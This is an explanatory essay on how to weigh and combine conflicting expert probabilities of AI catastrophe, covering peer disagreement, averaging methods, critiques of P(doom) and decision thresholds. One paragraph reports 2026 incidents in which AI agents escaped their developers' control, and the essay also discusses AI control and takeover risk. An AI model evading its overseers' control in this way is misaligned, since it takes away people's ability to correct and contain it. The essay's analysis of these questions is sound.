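This group was close on two of the three tests in the table and expected too much progress on one of them. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting twenty-four, so the comparison is unfair to the AI Impacts respondents. Researchers have not always erred towards caution, either. Respondents in later rounds of the AI Impacts survey expected 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 round to take longer than the 2016 group had thought.

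### Does misjudging speed matter for judging danger?

Experts who underestimated the speed of AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the danger, but not by very much. The median estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was a 2% risk by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On those figures, an expert who raised her probability of rapid progress from 50% to 90% would raise her estimate of the risk from 6% to 9.2%. That 3.2-point rise is small compared with the gap between a sceptic's 0.1% and a colleague's 25%.

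Most of that gap is about what very capable systems would do and how people would respond, and a forecast about mathematics doesn't test either. People who expected both rapid progress and disaster have so far been right about the progress, so they have earned more trust on questions of speed. Within Epoch AI's group, however, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

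One of Epoch AI's questions was more directly about danger. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had correctly thought that models would not invent new threats, but they underestimated how much a model could help a beginner. A single event forecast at 30% is weak evidence of bias, but an outsider could learn more about experts' judgement of danger from a long series of questions like this than from any number of mathematics tests.

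### When equals disagree

Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally likely to be right. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually reliable, but one gets $43 and the other $45. It seems unreasonable for either to insist on her own answer merely because it is hers.

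The equal-weight view, which Adam Elga has defended, generalises this by saying that you should give a disagreeing peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Its main rival, the steadfast view, allows someone to keep her opinion in at least some such cases. Thomas Kelly, for example, has argued that the original evidence still counts after a disagreement is discovered. On his view, if one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a slip, their answers are not equally justified, even though neither can yet tell who slipped.

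The steadfast view gives an outsider little guidance, because she can't tell which expert assessed the evidence correctly. The equal-weight view seems more useful, since she can give each expert the same weight, but it only applies to peers. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about a set of connected questions may not regard each other as peers. In the institute's 2023 project, sceptics and concerned participants disagreed about AI systems' goals, how well society would respond and how much to trust long arguments, so each side could reasonably doubt that the other was equally likely to be right about extinction.

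Giving two probabilities "equal weight" can also mean different things. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.8%.

### Three ways to average five opinions

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Three common ways to combine their estimates give very different results:

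| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% |

To take the geometric mean, an outsider first converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the second number in each pair gives about 16.9 million, and the fifth root of that is about 28. The combined odds are about 1 to 28, a probability of about 3.5%.

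Someone who uses the median assumes that extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights.

The mean suits an outsider who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. She has a one-in-five chance of facing a 50% risk, a one-in-five chance of facing a 10% risk, and so on, for an overall risk of 13.2%. If the expert who said 50% was careless, that result is far too high.

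The geometric mean measures differences as ratios, so a step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a step from 1% to about 9%. Unlike the ordinary mean, it gives the same result whether the outsider combines the five estimates before or after the experts adjust them for a new fact, provided they all agree on how strongly that fact points to a catastrophe. But it is very sensitive to low estimates. If the least worried expert said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other four thought, and some respondents to the AI Impacts survey did answer 0%.

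Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, it can be the wrong figure for a decision. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably low, but the overall chance of a catastrophe is 10.8%, which is the figure an insurer would need.

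The choice of method therefore depends on why the outsider thinks the experts differ. If she believes that one camp understands the problem but she can't tell which, the mean is the consistent choice. If she thinks they all interpret the same evidence with random error, the median or the geometric mean makes more sense. All of these methods give every expert the same weight, and none corrects an error that all five share.

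### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any method of averaging can turn guesses into knowledge. In their 2024 essay, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. People have compared it to the extinction of animals and to the industrial revolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

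Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how impact frequency depends on size. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the kind of speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer. They conclude that the forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than other people's.

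They argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The difference is vital for extinction, whose true probability might be one in a million. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the first forecaster is better, using their overall scores on a common scoring rule.

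A more targeted test, using only events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance, would need far fewer events. If the deadlines for 500 of them passed and none had happened, 1% was almost certainly too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result less than once in a hundred times. The test would not answer their more basic objection, that skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to superintelligence.

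They also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. But that can't explain the AI Impacts results, because those respondents received $50 whatever they answered.

They accept that companies and academics may find such forecasts useful, and they support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs. But they think a government that limits people's freedom must give reasons the public can examine, and that "experts guessed 10%" is not such a reason. They recommend that policymakers ignore surveys that simply average researchers' opinions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects to the 10% estimate from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. She says the number sounds scientific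 and so lends authority to a claim with no data behind it.

AI experts probably do have some special knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who must choose to trust trained forecasters over AI experts, but in the same tournament, the experts gave AI winning the Olympiad gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Knowing about AI seems to help with predicting its abilities, even if it doesn't help with the rest of the question.

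Narayanan and Kapoor returned to AI safety on 14 September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they take a position between safety researchers, who mostly saw a failure of alignment, and security specialists, who mostly saw carelessness. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but they don't think controlling AI agents is a solved problem. They want more investment in methods of control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability.

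According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), the essay appeared within a week of Hubinger's 10% estimate but didn't respond to it directly. That is consistent with their view that such numbers don't deserve much attention. The essay also shows that people can propose serious safety measures without stating a probability of extinction.

### Deciding without a number

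Governments can't avoid guessing about the risk, as Katja Grace said in answer to critics of the AI Impacts survey. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%, because a tenth of 0.1% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. Officials who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the risk were lower than that or the safeguard less effective, even if they never mention a number.

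Writing down a probability at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. It proposes using them alongside other tools, such as scenario planning.

The example also shows that a decision may not require a precise estimate. A researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting with the decision and working out what probability would change it. If the threshold is 0.1%, a true risk of either 2% or 17% justifies the safeguard. One of Hanania's readers uses the same two figures to argue that either one calls for an effort to make extinction far less likely.

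Whether experts agree on a precaution depends on its price. If a precaution removed the same tenth of the risk but cost $1 trillion, the threshold for accepting it would be 10%, so someone who put the risk at 2% would reject it and someone who put it at 17% would accept it. Experts who disagree about P(doom) may therefore agree on cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, and still disagree about a long pause.

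Aryeh Englander made a different objection in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They had written that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident about that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

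Any P(doom) also depends on how much prevention the forecaster expects. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that AI has no natural baseline without prevention, because companies always do some work to make their systems controllable. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the policy they have in mind. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. His figure is still a judgement, but a government can tell which course of action it applies to.

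### What precautions cost

Sceptics answer that the $10 billion safeguard is too convenient an example, because the measures people actually propose can have large and uncertain drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limits on openly released AI models, which would hurt everyone who benefits from them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They discuss the drawbacks of such measures again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the institute, and prefer to invest in resilience, the ability of hospitals, power grids and other institutions to withstand attacks and recover from them.

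They also warn that even a very small probability can justify anything if the stakes are large enough. This reasoning comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Suppose someone counts 10,000 trillion people who might live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then equals ten million expected deaths, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile. But a critic could just as easily make up a one-in-a-billion chance that the precaution itself leads to extinction, perhaps by starting a war, and the two would cancel out.

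The comparison with Pascal is convincing for a risk of one in a billion. It is much weaker for 5%, since people routinely insure their houses against fire, which is far less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has shown that the 5% estimate has a better basis than one in a billion. So the argument about Pascal depends on whether experts' opinions are evidence at all.

Their preferred policies depend on disputed judgements too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of their claims, including that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it. If the paper is right, resilience and better security would help but not be enough. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics with a background in environmental policy, recommends examining each path to disaster and the assumptions behind it. That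 is good advice for both sides, because an outsider can learn more from a dispute about a particular step in an argument than from one about the overall probability of disaster.

### Reporting disagreement without averaging it

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads with the backing of more than 30 countries, is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. Its 2026 edition gives no combined probability of catastrophe. It first states what the evidence supports, for example that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, a finding that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also reports. It then describes how experts disagree about future systems. Some consider a loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and some think it deserves attention mainly because it would be so severe.

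The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. Describing this choice is more honest than giving readers a single number. Averaging the estimates Axios lists would also mean little, because they range from that of LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to that of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put it at 99.99%.

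The phrase "some experts" could mean five people or half the field, so a reader can't tell whether Yampolskiy's view is common or almost unique. Survey results can show this without being reduced to an average. In the December 2024 survey, for instance, half of respondents gave estimates between 1% and 25%, which shows both how much researchers disagree and how unusual Yampolskiy's 99.99% is.
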